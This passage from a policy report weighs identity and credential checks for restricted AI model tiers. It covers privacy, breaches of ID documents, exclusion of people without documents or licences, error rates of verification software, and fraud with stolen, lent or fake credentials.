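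Flamini and colleagues later pointed out that the unlinkability of such credentials "makes misuse easier", because people can share a credential without anyone noticing. Tying it to one phone makes sharing harder but doesn't prevent it. A fixed pseudonym helps reveal sharing, because if Dr Brandt let 500 strangers use her credential, the provider would see unusually heavy use under a single pseudonym.

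These pseudonyms don't reveal the user's name to the provider, so they give investigators no direct lead. Companies can't share a list of banned pseudonyms, because each company sees a different one for the same user, and this rules out the shared exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues want for biological design tools. A ban also fails if the user can get a second credential, either from another issuer or by reporting a lost phone and starting again with a new secret. The issuer could prevent this by giving each person one secret for life, but if it kept copies of the secrets, it could compute everyone's pseudonyms.

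The user gives up privacy within the service. The provider can gather everything user 13 has asked, and if she mentions her name once, the provider can attach it to the whole history.

Cryptographers have also designed ways to reveal a name only when necessary. The wallet could send the provider Dr Brandt's name in encrypted form, along with a proof that it was the right name, and only a court or another independent body would have the key. The provider couldn't read the name, but Dr Brandt could still be identified in a serious case. Users would have to trust whoever held the key, though, and a government could later widen the list of cases that justify using it. EDPS suggests a similar approach for fraud investigations, in which officials first link suspicious transactions without identifying anyone and seek a name only if they need one.

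Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), in its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, asks for a clear separation between wallet uses that require identification and uses that don't. EU lawmakers would have to decide whether access to a dangerous AI capability requires identification. A pseudonym might well be enough for ordinary security work, but the case for requiring a name is stronger where one answer could do irreversible harm.

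### Leaks of identity documents

In September 2025, hackers stole identity documents that users had sent to Discord, a chat platform. Discord said that about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million photographs, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. Windows Central's *Hackers infiltrate Discord’s ID checks, and it's bad news* reports the hackers' claim that the breach lasted 58 hours.

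Fortune (2026) reported that Discord described the attack as a breach of its customer support contractor, 5CA. 5CA denied that the hackers had got in through its systems. The documents came from people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams, including some who had appealed against a decision about their age. Even with a flawless automated check, Discord could still have lost these documents, because staff need to see the evidence when someone disputes a result.

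An appeals process at an AI company protects honest users whom the identity check has wrongly rejected, but it also gives more staff a reason to open those users' documents.

Other leaks had simpler causes. In July 2025, the dating advice app Tea exposed about 13,000 selfies and photos of IDs that women had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea had left them in an old storage system that outsiders could open. In 2024, journalists found that an administrator's login details at AU10TIX, an Israeli identity-checking firm, had been online for more than a year. They gave access to a system with links to users' documents, though AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the login details. South Korea's real-name law had earlier led websites to collect identity numbers, and hackers stole many of them.

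A stolen password is easy to change, but a passport takes time and money to replace, and a face can't be replaced. *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, by ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt website certificates, criticises document uploads for this reason. It recommends proofs based on digital credentials, which don't give the website a picture that could be stolen.

### How long firms keep the images

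Deleting identity documents quickly limits what a thief can steal. The company that orders a check from Persona can set how long Persona keeps the documents. Fortune reported that in a test with some Discord users, Persona could store what they submitted for up to seven days. That limit doesn't automatically apply to the checks Persona runs for OpenAI or Anthropic.

Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps its users' data. According to Anthropic's help page, Persona must delete the data in line with Anthropic's limits and the law, but the page gives no number of days. Besides pictures, the data can include a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software uses to compare faces. SC Media reported that Anthropic's privacy policy from July 2026 covers these templates. Illinois, which has one of the stricter laws on such measurements, requires companies to destroy them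 once they have served their purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company.

Anthropic's help page is slightly inconsistent about how verification data may be used. Near the top, Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who users are and "not for any other purposes". Further down, it allows Persona to use the data to improve its fraud prevention. This is a common arrangement and probably makes the checks better, but it goes beyond confirming who users are. Anthropic also says that it doesn't train its models on identity data and shares the data with outsiders only when the law requires it.

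OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone has to keep a record of who has already verified. A company could delete the passport picture and keep only a scrambled version of the passport number, made with a secret key so that a thief couldn't recover the original. This would reveal little, but it would stop working once the person renewed their passport and got a new number. To recognise the person after that, the company would have to keep their name and birth date, or measurements of their face.

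To compare providers, a user would need to know how long each one keeps the picture, the face measurements and the record of the result. That record may matter most over the long term, because a company can delete the passport picture after a week and still have a verified name attached to years of conversations.

### Private and state checks

The best argument for using private firms to check identity is that the state is not involved. When Dr Brandt sends a photograph of her passport to Persona, her government usually does not learn that she uses the model. It could learn this from a state login, which was one of the Chinese legal scholars' objections to their country's online identity service. They also feared that the state could cut someone off from many services at once, whereas a rejection by a private firm affects only the companies that rely on that firm.

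A government can still seek private records, since both the AI provider and the checking firm must respond to valid legal demands. But officials then have to ask about particular people, and a company or a judge may refuse. These limits protect users, though only weakly in countries without independent courts.

One argument for state credentials is that they tell the state nothing new about the user's identity. The passport office already has Dr Brandt's photograph and date of birth, while every private check creates another copy. Citizens can also hold a state system to account through legislation and elections, and the state has no products to improve with their data. The EU wallet will keep a log of every service its user has dealt with, whereas few people could list all the companies to which they have sent a passport photograph.

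States leak data too, and on a larger scale. In 2018, an Indian journalist paid 500 rupees, about $8, for a login that displayed the name, address and photograph behind any Aadhaar number. The authority that runs the system said the fingerprints and eye scans were safe.

Whether an official credential or a private firm's identity check is better for a user's privacy depends partly on whom she has reason to fear. Dr Brandt might well prefer her medical board's credential to leaving her passport with another company, because the board already knows she is a physician. A security researcher who studies the spyware her own government buys has good reason to choose the private firm.

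## Who is shut out

Offering a choice between a state credential and a private firm's check does not help users who can pass neither. Some people have no official identity. Others have a passport or an identity card but no digital version that a website can check. Independent security researchers, students, carers and retired doctors may know a subject well but hold no licence in it. Some people with every document the provider requires still fail because the software makes a mistake.

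Fixing one of these problems rarely helps with the others. Better face-matching software doesn't help a researcher whose profession has no licence. Creating a licence could help that researcher, but not a doctor whose passport the software can't read.

### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

The AI companies don't report in their guidance how many honest people their checks turn away. The best evidence on what happens when an authority adds an identity check to something people already receive comes from a food programme in India, which Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*.

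Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, provides subsidised grain through local shops. Families used to need only a ration card. The state then required a family member to scan a fingerprint at the shop, where a machine compared it with that person's record in Aadhaar, the national identity system. Economists working with the state randomly chose which of 132 subdistricts would get the new check first, and compared households in subdistricts with and without it. The 132 subdistricts had about 15 million beneficiaries in total.

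The state wanted to reduce leakage, meaning grain the government sends out that never reaches the people entitled to it. The fingerprint check alone didn't reduce it. Average benefits barely changed, but they fell by about 10% for the roughly 23% of households that hadn't linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand.

The fingerprint check did so little to reduce leakage because few people were collecting grain under false names. More often, shopkeepers gave customers less than they were due and sold the rest. The check could not detect this because it confirmed only that the customer had come to the shop.

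In 2017, the state began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and reduced its deliveries accordingly. Leakage fell a great deal, but families also received less, partly because some shops had already sold the grain they were supposed to have. Roughly a fifth to a third of the cut in deliveries came out of what households had been getting. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point.

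An AI provider could repeat Jharkhand's first mistake. If most misuse came from approved insiders or stolen accounts, a stricter document check at sign-up would turn away more honest applicants without reducing that misuse. A provider that looked only at average use might not notice, just as an average over all of Claude's conversations is a poor measure of the burden on virologists.

Losing a model tier is a smaller loss than losing rations. A family without rations may go hungry, while a biologist without the model tier can read papers, ask a colleague or try another model. She is also much more likely than a poor household in Jharkhand to have a passport. But the Indian check was less strict in one respect, because any listed member of the family could give the fingerprint, whereas nobody in Dr Brandt's household can take a provider's check for her if she fails it.

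### Counting people without an identity

About 800 million people have no official identity document, down from 1 billion in 2017, according to the World Bank's latest estimates, presented in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). Most of these people live in low-income countries and sub-Saharan Africa.

Nobody can count these people directly, since they are missing from the records. The World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* estimates the number of adults mainly from the Global Findex, an international survey that asks people whether they have an ID, and the number of children from birth registration rates collected by UNICEF. According to its summary of the previous edition, children with unregistered births made up over half of the total. If that is still true, fewer than 400 million adults, the group that might apply for an AI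 tier, have no ID.

In the same edition, 46% of adults without an ID in low-income countries said they lacked the documents needed to get one, 44% said the registration office was too far away, and 40% said an ID cost too much. Nearly 40% of people without an ID worldwide had trouble getting a SIM card or mobile phone service. A chatbot that identifies its users only by phone number, as most Chinese ones do, would therefore exclude many of the same people.

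Many more people, over 2.8 billion, have no access to a digital identity they can use online, and about 1.8 billion of them are adults. This count overlaps with the first. It seems to depend largely on whether a person's country offers such an identity, so it leaves out people who could get one but haven't. In Vietnam, 70% of people own a digital ID but fewer than 20% have used it. In Turkey, 86% of adults own one and 53% have used it to confirm who they are online.

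Women are significantly less likely than men to own or use a digital ID in 14 countries. The gap in ownership is 11 percentage points in Turkey and 9 in Indonesia, although in Mongolia ownership is 8 points higher among women. Eichholtzer notes that the gender gap is closing for basic identity documents but reappearing for digital ones. A provider that switched from photographed documents to e-IDs could therefore exclude more women in some countries, even if the e-ID were more secure and more private.

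These global totals overstate the problem for a narrow tier, such as one for research on dangerous viruses, because few people without ID are trying to do that work. The totals would matter far more if providers required an identity check for ordinary use.

### Documents and phones in rich countries

Britain has no national identity card, and in July 2026 the government dropped its plan for a state-issued digital identity. People still mostly prove who they are with passports and driving licences, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). To turn one of these into a digital identity, they typically need a phone that can read the chip in a passport and record a short video.

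McMorrin (2026), a member of parliament, states in *Digital ID* that one in ten British citizens has no photo ID, but gives no source. In a 2021 survey for the Cabinet Office, 98% of people had some form of photo ID, but only 91% had one that was in date and still looked like them. The 91% roughly matches McMorrin's figure and is the more relevant number here, because an expired licence will usually fail an online check. People with severely limiting disabilities were less likely than others to have any photo ID.

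Disabled people are also less likely to have a smartphone. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of disabled American adults owned one, against 88% of other adults. Even with a smartphone, a blind user may struggle to centre her face in the frame, and someone with a tremor may not be able to hold a card still enough to photograph.

Citizens Advice, a British charity, surveyed 175 of its advisers, who said that 82% of their clients lack reliable internet access or struggle with online applications. People go to the charity because they are having difficulties, so the figure is a poor guide to the whole population. But it does suggest that the same people often have several of these problems at once. The UK government similarly wrote in its consultation on the abandoned plan that people who need additional support are often those who struggle most to prove their identity.

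An e-ID could help some of the people shut out, because a state could give one to a person who has never had a passport or learned to drive. This is one reason McMorrin supported the plan. The overall effect on exclusion would depend on whether people could get and use an e-ID without an expensive phone.

Other people could pass a check but would rather not take one. In a survey described in the UK government's *A maturing market* (2026), 71% of respondents expected digital identity services to be important over the next five years, but only 43% viewed the direction of these services positively.

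### When the software rejects the right person

In the largest public test of its kind, the US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 people to try five commercial products that compare an identity document with a selfie. Participants used their own phones in their own surroundings and tried the products in random order. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each product rejected people who presented their own genuine documents. It includes rejections for any reason, such as a blurred photograph, a failed document check or a face that the software didn't recognise.

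The paper refers to the products by code names:

| Product | Genuine users rejected | Margin for judging groups | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
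| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | None |

Fatima and colleagues treated a product as equitable if no group's rejection rate fell outside the margin. This sensibly avoids mistaking chance for bias, but it can miss real differences. Badger could have rejected one group 22% of the time and still passed. For three products, including Badger, the rejection rate for people with the darkest skin was close to the upper limit. The safest conclusion is that two products showed racial disparities, one favouring Asian American and Pacific Islander participants and one against Black participants, and that the study was too small to rule out moderate disparities in the other three. The study also didn't compare disabled people with everyone else.

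Even the best product would reject 105 of every 1,000 genuine physicians on their first attempt. If a second attempt were independent of the first, only about 11 would fail twice. But a physician with a worn licence and a poor camera would still have both on the second attempt, so the true number is probably higher. The study may also understate the problem, because it left out people who gave up partway through.

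The US Department of Homeland Security has tested the parts of such a check separately. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the department tried 16 face-matching systems on 1,632 volunteers. Three of the systems failed to match more than half of the pairs of photographs of the same person, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Most systems reliably extracted the photograph from the document for everyone, but a couple of vendors' systems had more trouble with some demographic groups than others.

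The systems that check whether a document is genuine did worse. One rejected only 0.6% of real documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that another rejected more than 97% of real documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. So a provider can't assume that a check that turns many people away also keeps attackers out.

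In an earlier round of tests by the Department of Homeland Security, the results also depended on which US state had issued the document and which phone the person used (Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*). The department recommended document checks with error rates below 10%, and NIST included that limit in its identity standard. All five products in the General Services Administration's study had error rates above 10%, though that study measured the whole process, not just the document check.

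A user who passes identity verification can still fail at the next step, when the provider looks for her in a professional register. The National Audit Office treats matching records as a separate problem from verification, because the same person may appear as "J. Smith" in one database and "John H. Smith" in another. A strict matching rule will reject some people who have changed their names.

### Knowledge without a licence

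In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware locked computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Marcus Hutchins, a self-taught British researcher, noticed that the program tried to contact an unregistered web address. When he registered it, the program stopped spreading. Hutchins had no professional licence, because computer security doesn't have one. Two years later, he pleaded guilty to writing banking malware before the attack. A provider that required formal qualifications or a clean record might well have refused him. Refusing him would have been right in 2014, when he was involved with the malware.

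Nobody seems to have measured how much useful security work comes from people like him, who have no institution to vouch for them. Google says it paid nearly $12 million in 2024 to more than 600 researchers from outside the company who reported flaws in its products, but many of them probably work for security firms that could vouch for them.

In security, a public record of reported flaws can replace a licence. It is good evidence of skill and some evidence of good conduct, and a reviewer can check it in minutes. But newcomers have no record. If finding serious flaws increasingly requires an advanced model, and access to one requires such a record, young researchers will have to start by joining a company.

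Outsiders have a harder time contributing to biology, because much of the work needs a laboratory and there is no equivalent of the bug report. But they sometimes do. In 2011, players of Foldit, an online game run by scientists at the University of Washington, worked out the shape of an enzyme from a monkey virus in about three weeks, after specialists had tried for more than a decade. Few of the players had any training in biochemistry. The scientists provided and controlled the tools and checked the answer, so the case supports supervised access for outsiders more than unrestricted access.

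Some resources already have rules that exclude people like the Foldit players. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, asks users for an institutional email address, as Carter and Butchello note, and OpenAI's programmes for biologists accept only organisations. A doctoral student can usually ask her university to apply, but a recently retired virologist may have lost her institutional email address, even though she knows as much as she did before she retired.

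Retired doctors have the same difficulty with licences, but a regulator can solve it quickly. In March 2020, Britain's General Medical Council gave temporary registration to more than 11,000 doctors who had recently left practice, so they could help with the pandemic. A licence check would have admitted them as soon as the register changed.

### The patient's own question

Dr Brandt's patient has more at stake than she does in her question about which changes in the virus would defeat his antibody drug. Under a licence rule, she might get an answer, but he would be refused one.

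A doctor with access to the AI can tell her patient what she learns, and for many patients that will be enough. But she may be too busy to ask it, or may not think of the question, and she can't give the patient a second opinion on her own advice. Families sometimes find what clinicians have missed. In 2016, Steffanie Strathdee's husband was dying of a drug-resistant infection in a California hospital. Strathdee, an epidemiologist without a medical licence, searched the scientific literature and suggested treating him with viruses that kill bacteria. She and his doctors found researchers who could supply them, and he recovered. A medical licence check would have denied her access to such an AI, though her university could have vouched for her.

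The patient usually needs a narrower answer than a researcher does. He may want to know whether his drug is still likely to work against the variant named in his laboratory report. The model could answer that, and explain what to ask his doctor, without listing other changes that would help a virus escape. Providers could look for these safer versions of a question before restricting it to professionals.

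The case for refusing the patient also depends on why the answer is restricted. If it might help someone start an epidemic, his need has to be weighed against the danger to everyone else. The case is much weaker if the only risk is that he might misunderstand the answer and harm himself, since he could ask for a plainer explanation and has a strong interest in getting it right.

### Does a gate take anything away?

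Supporters of access tiers can reply that the tiers take nothing away from people who already lacked access. As Wybitul argues, this is largely right for requests that models already refuse, because an independent virologist gets the same refusal as before. Refusing physicians as well would be fairer only by leaving more people without help.

The reply fails when the provider starts requiring a check for answers that used to be available without one. Wybitul suggests that providers introduce such a check for some users first, measure how much useful work it prevents, and adjust it. They might find that a looser filter or an easier check stops nearly as many attackers.

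It can also fail less visibly. AI companies release new models every few months and choose new default safeguards each time, so what the model refused before isn't a fixed baseline. Once hospitals and large security firms have their own tier, the customers with the most influence no longer suffer from an overcautious default, and the company has less reason to improve it. Unverified users could then miss out on answers they would otherwise have received, without losing any access they already had. This hasn't happened everywhere; in August 2026, Anthropic relaxed its default biology safeguards for all users of Fable 5. To show that its tiers weren't making the default worse, a company could test every new model, without verification, on the same harmless expert questions and publish the refusal rate.

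Some users lose out even if their default access stays the same. Companies that pay for reports of security flaws usually pay only the first person to report each one. If approved teams can search with GPT-6 Cyber and an independent researcher can't, the teams will often report flaws before she does, and she will earn less. The public isn't necessarily worse off, because it benefits when anyone honest finds a flaw sooner.

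### What would let more people in

The simplest safeguard is to keep an older route open while the new one is introduced. Before the Jharkhand study, the same three economists ran a trial in another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, covering 157 subdistricts and about 19 million people. The state paid wages and pensions through biometric smartcards, but officials kept paying people without cards. Leakage fell, workers got their money faster, and the economists found no sign that people lost access. The two programmes differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the open route explains the different results, but it is the best available evidence for this safeguard.

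A tier of dangerous AI capabilities needs an alternative to the digital identity check that is similarly strong, such as a video call or a visit to an office, because attackers would choose the weaker route.

Wybitul suggests manual review as an interim measure for users who face structural barriers, such as living where nobody issues the required certificate. It needs enough reviewers to avoid long waits. When American states used the identity firm ID.me to check claims for unemployment benefit during the pandemic, people whom the software couldn't verify had to wait for a video call. A congressional investigation found that the average wait had exceeded four hours in 14 states. Staffing should be more manageable for a specialised AI tier, which has far fewer applicants.

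Vouching helps people who know someone the provider trusts. At least 60 countries have some alternative for people who apply for an ID without the usual documents, according to the World Bank. India allowed approved "introducers" to vouch for people who wanted an Aadhaar number, but by 2015 only about 0.03% of holders had enrolled that way. Either very few people needed an introducer or those who did couldn't find one. Feldman and colleagues propose making institutions responsible for checking their users, which would give an institution little reason to vouch for a stranger. Professional societies, community laboratories and bug bounty organisers might be more willing, since they work with outsiders.

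An appeal most helps people the software has wrongly rejected, and it works only if someone can review the evidence and change the result. OpenAI's support staff can't do that for its security programme. There seem to be no published figures on how often appeals against AI companies' identity checks succeed. A high success rate would be good evidence that the first check was too strict.

Supervised access could admit people with weaker credentials. Carter and Butchello argue that a tool on the developer's servers can reach more people than a downloadable one, because users don't need powerful computers or as much technical skill. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins, but gives the full model only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. A provider could similarly give an unaffiliated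 biologist a few queries a day, with closer monitoring, and raise the limit as she builds a record. She would give up some privacy, and the provider would have to pay people to review what the monitoring flags.

All these remedies require the user to apply for something. A better default tier doesn't, so it is the only one that reaches people with no documents, no phone and no sponsor. It may also have the largest measured effect. Anthropic's August update cut biology diversions by about 85% without identity checks. But the retired virologist's questions still go to the weaker model.

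## Stolen, lent and fraudulently obtained credentials

Identity checks let some dishonest people through, in addition to turning away honest ones. Criminals have obtained real licences with false diplomas, opened accounts in other people's names, taken over accounts and rented out stolen identities. AI companies have published almost nothing about how often this happens to them, so most of the evidence comes from health care and freelance work, where people can quickly make money with a false credential.

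### Real licences, false diplomas

From 2016 to 2022, several nursing schools in Florida sold diplomas and transcripts to people who hadn't done the training. About 7,600 people paid an average of $15,000 each, according to Fortune (2023). The documents let them sit the national nursing exam, and anyone who passed could get a state licence. Prosecutors say about 2,400 of them passed and found work as nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *How did 2,800 nurses with fake degrees pass the NCLEX?* gives a higher figure from one of the investigators, 37% of buyers, or about 2,800 people.

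These nurses were who they said they were and their licences were genuine, so an AI provider could have checked a nurse's passport, found her in the register and verified her board's signature without noticing anything wrong. The schools were accredited, as HHS-OIG's *2023 Operation Nightingale Enforcement Action* (2023) notes, and their own staff prepared the papers, so even a board that asked a school to confirm a diploma would probably have been told it was real.

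Exam results helped to expose the scheme when Florida's auditors noticed poor pass rates at three schools (Pezenik, 2023, *Fake nursing degree*). Officials found no evidence that the nurses had harmed patients, perhaps because some of those who passed were already practical nurses or had worked in health care abroad. The exam was a better barrier than the diploma, since more than 60% of the buyers never passed it. But an exam tests knowledge, and a tier for dangerous biology also has to keep out people who know the subject well.

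The investigation, Operation Nightingale, led to 30 convictions in 2023. Two years later, prosecutors charged 12 more people over about 7,300 false diplomas, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*. It is unclear whether these diplomas include some of the original 7,600. The Justice Department has since added a thirteenth defendant.

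Some buyers obtained licences valid in many states, under an agreement that 43 states have joined. One board's mistake could therefore let an untrained nurse work in hospitals in other states. An AI provider that accepted credentials from every medical board in the US or the EU would have the same problem, because an attacker could apply to whichever board was easiest to fool.

### How long the licences lasted

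State boards had to decide which nurses to suspend, and some of the graduates were innocent. New York told 903 nurses who had attended the schools to give up their licences or prove that they had trained properly, and said it expected some to be properly licensed. In Texas, 23 nurses could keep working while the board considered their cases. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, removed 89 nurses from patient care as soon as federal officials identified them.

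Maryland's board acted earlier than most. The Maryland Board of Nursing's *Operation Nightingale and the Fraudulent Nursing School Investigation* lists its first suspension in November 2021, more than a year before the scheme became public. But the board suspended 18 nurses over four days in March 2023, about six weeks after the announcement, and others only in July and August. State auditors later examined 259 suspect licences and found that 131 of the holders had been working in the state's health system. In April 2025 the board was still missing records for 26 cases, according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025).

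An AI provider that searched the registers every night would still have given these nurses access for all that time. It could have acted sooner by closing a tier to everyone whose qualification came from the suspect schools, as Veterans Affairs did with its staff, but it would have needed to know where each user had trained. A credential that shows only "registered nurse" protects privacy better but doesn't give the provider that information.

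### German professional cards

In December 2019, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of security researchers, showed they could obtain a physician's electronic health professional card without being that physician. They also obtained a card that identifies a medical practice. In reply to questions from MPs, the German government said investigators had found only two cases involving professional cards, both demonstrations that the cardholders had agreed to (Bundestag, *Schwachstellen bei der Ausgabe von elektronischen Ausweisen und Komponenten der Telematikinfrastruktur*, 2020).

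The weakness was in how the issuers checked applicants; the cryptography on the card worked as designed. Accredited assessors had approved the identification methods, but the security rules for the card firms didn't cover applications and delivery, because the chambers and other bodies that issue the cards were responsible for those. The firms switched off the methods within a day of hearing from the club. Authorities halted the issue of cards, fixed the faults and then resumed it.

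That response was good, but similar problems returned. In December 2024, researchers from the club showed that they could order other people's health insurance cards in 10 to 20 minutes, according to heise online's *38C3*. A year later, heise online's *39C3* reported that one of them, Bianca Kastl, still saw structural weaknesses in how health cards and professional cards were issued. The researchers were looking for faults, so their success doesn't show how often criminals do the same. But it suggests that a provider relying on the German card should check how the chambers deliver it as well as how its chip works.

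### Impostors with a real doctor's name

American criminals have also used other people's licences. Between 2020 and 2023, a group led by Benjamin Washington of Maryland opened electronic prescribing accounts in the names of dozens of doctors and sent at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions, including for oxycodone. The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison* reports that a judge sentenced him to 65 months in January 2026. The first identity check had failed, and checking the register would not have exposed the impostors because the doctors' licences were in good standing throughout.

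In another case, thieves took over genuine accounts. Devin Magarian of Florida pleaded guilty in November 2026 to a 15-month scheme. He and his associates sent thousands of prescriptions for invented patients and earned between $75,000 and $250,000 a month, according to *Florida man pleads guilty in prescription oxycodone scheme that victimized Nassau doctors* (Mullarkey, 2026).

These crimes happened despite the strict federal rules on electronic prescribing. Each doctor receives a monthly list of their prescriptions, but it arrives too late when thieves sign large numbers of prescriptions within hours, as Magarian's group sometimes did. For an AI tier, a daily limit on restricted answers would reduce the damage more than a monthly report to the user.

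Other impostors may have avoided the electronic system. In August 2026, prosecutors charged a Chicago man with posing as about 60 physicians in 19 states, mainly to get weight-loss and diabetes drugs for customers. He allegedly telephoned about 261 pharmacies more than 3,300 times, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Chicago man charged with stealing physicians’ identities to fraudulently obtain GLP-1 drugs*. These drugs aren't subject to the strict rules for controlled substances, and pharmacies still take orders for them by telephone. An AI provider would leave a similar gap if it had an excellent credential check but let support staff approve people over the phone.

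### Rented identities

People can buy or rent stolen identities. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that supplied stolen American identities to IT workers abroad, and the Justice Department says he managed as many as 871. His customers included North Koreans whose wages helped fund their government. CyberScoop reports that he created more than 2,500 fraudulent accounts on job sites and other services, and that a court sentenced him to five years in prison in February 2026.

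Other people lend their own identities. In November 2025, three Americans pleaded guilty to letting overseas IT workers use theirs to get jobs. According to the Justice Department, one of the three, then in the US Army, received at least $51,000, and the other two received less than $5,000 each. Someone who lends their identity can pass every check in person, show a real passport and log in whenever the borrower asks.

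These customers wanted salaries, so the cases are little evidence of what somebody would pay for access to a restricted AI model. But they show that a market for verified accounts can grow to hundreds of identities, and that some people will risk prison for a few thousand dollars. A licence may be harder to rent than an ordinary identity, because fewer people have one and they have more to lose.

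### Faked faces

A remote identity check depends on a camera, and software can now produce convincing faces and documents. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, warned, without giving a count, that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, many of them meant to defeat identity checks. In the Department of Homeland Security's recent tests, some products resisted faked selfies much better than others, so a provider's risk depends partly on which firm it hires.

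In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club showed that video identification, in which an applicant shows a document to a camera, was insecure. One of its members used it to gain access to a test person's electronic patient file. German health insurers then stopped using all such services, whether or not the researchers had tested them, according to Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden, a data protection consultancy. The club said that the companies running these checks should have to prove that the checks are secure, instead of leaving the public to find the faults.

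Germany's electronic identity card can share only the necessary facts about its holder. A faked face can't produce the signature from the card's chip, although it might help someone get a card.

### Holders who misuse their own access

No identity check can detect whether a valid credential holder has bad intentions. In May 2026, a jury convicted a Texas physician of unlawfully distributing more than a million pills of opioids and other controlled drugs, according to the Justice Department's *Texas Doctor Convicted for Illegally Distributing More than a Million Pills* (2026). A stronger login would only have confirmed the doctor's identity.

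DEA's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Leads to Forty-One Count Indictment* reports 928 cases since October 2025 in which the agency has tried to revoke someone's authority to prescribe or handle controlled drugs. About 1.1 million doctors can prescribe these drugs electronically, so if all the cases involved such doctors, they would make up fewer than 1 in 1,000. This comparison is rough because some cases involve pharmacies or paperwork, and the agency doesn't find everyone who abuses their authority. Still, it suggests that a mostly honest profession can contain hundreds of people who abuse a dangerous permission.

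AI companies also give access to contractors. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a security model that Anthropic had restricted to a small group of organisations. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The group had reportedly used the model since its release, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. These users didn't need to get past the check on customers, so a provider has to count its own staff and suppliers among the people who hold a dangerous permission.

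### How many stolen accounts to expect

The number of stolen accounts depends on how many people have access and how well each account is protected. If N verified users each have a probability p of losing control of their account in a year, the expected number of compromised accounts that year is N × p. The rates below are illustrative, since no AI company has published its own.

| Yearly takeover rate | 1,000 users | 100,000 users |
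|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,000 |

A tier with 100,000 users at the lower rate has ten times as many stolen accounts as one with 1,000 users at the higher rate. A provider that opens a small, well-run tier to a whole profession could therefore have more stolen accounts even if it greatly improves its security.

For the most dangerous capabilities, a single stolen account may be enough to cause serious harm. If each of N accounts has an independent probability p of being taken over in a year, the probability of at least one takeover that year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.1%, this is about 63% for 1,000 accounts and almost 100% for 100,000. Takeovers may not be independent, though, because a shared fault, like the one in Estonia's identity cards, could expose thousands of accounts at once after years without a problem.

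The prescribing cases are weak evidence of how often credentials are compromised. Even 100 compromised prescribers in a year would be only about 1 in 11,000 of those who can send electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, but prosecutors know only about the schemes they uncover. Attackers might also try harder to break into a smaller group of accounts that gave access to something more valuable.

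The number of accounts that thieves control also depends on how long they keep each one. With 1,000 takeovers a year and an average of ten days before anyone notices, thieves control about 27 accounts at any moment. If the provider notices within a day, the number falls to about three.

### What each safeguard stops

Hardware keys and device binding, which ties a digital credential to one phone, mainly lower the takeover rate. Monitoring and quick revocation shorten the time a thief or dishonest holder has access.

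| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key | Logging in with a stolen password, or through a fake website | False identities at sign-up, a key lent with its PIN, and dishonest holders |
| Device binding | Copying a credential to a second phone | Issuing the credential to an impostor's phone, and lending the phone |
| Prompt revocation | Further use once someone has found the problem | Everything that happens before then |
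| Use monitoring | Long or unusual patterns of misuse, whoever is logged in | A few careful questions that fit the user's job |

A hardware key like the one OpenAI requires for Daybreak Blue would probably have prevented many of Magarian's takeovers, because many of the doctors had first lost control of their phones. It wouldn't have stopped Washington's group, which opened new accounts and could have registered its own keys. It also wouldn't have stopped the nurses with false diplomas, because it would have protected access they shouldn't have had.

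Revocation depends on somebody noticing the loss or fraud. A doctor may quickly realise that she has lost her key, but she won't know that an impostor has opened a second account in her name. The provider could send a notice to her address in the professional register whenever someone signs up with her licence. This would be cheap, and it would have given the doctors in Washington's case a chance to object, unless the criminals had changed the register first.

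Monitoring covers the most cases, including insiders. Feldman and colleagues consider it a necessary complement to identity checks, since verification alone can't detect gradual misuse and monitoring alone can't connect misuse to a person. Monitoring works best when misuse looks very different from honest work. A doctor who signs hundreds of opioid prescriptions in an afternoon is much easier to notice than a virologist who asks three dangerous questions in a year among hundreds of ordinary ones.

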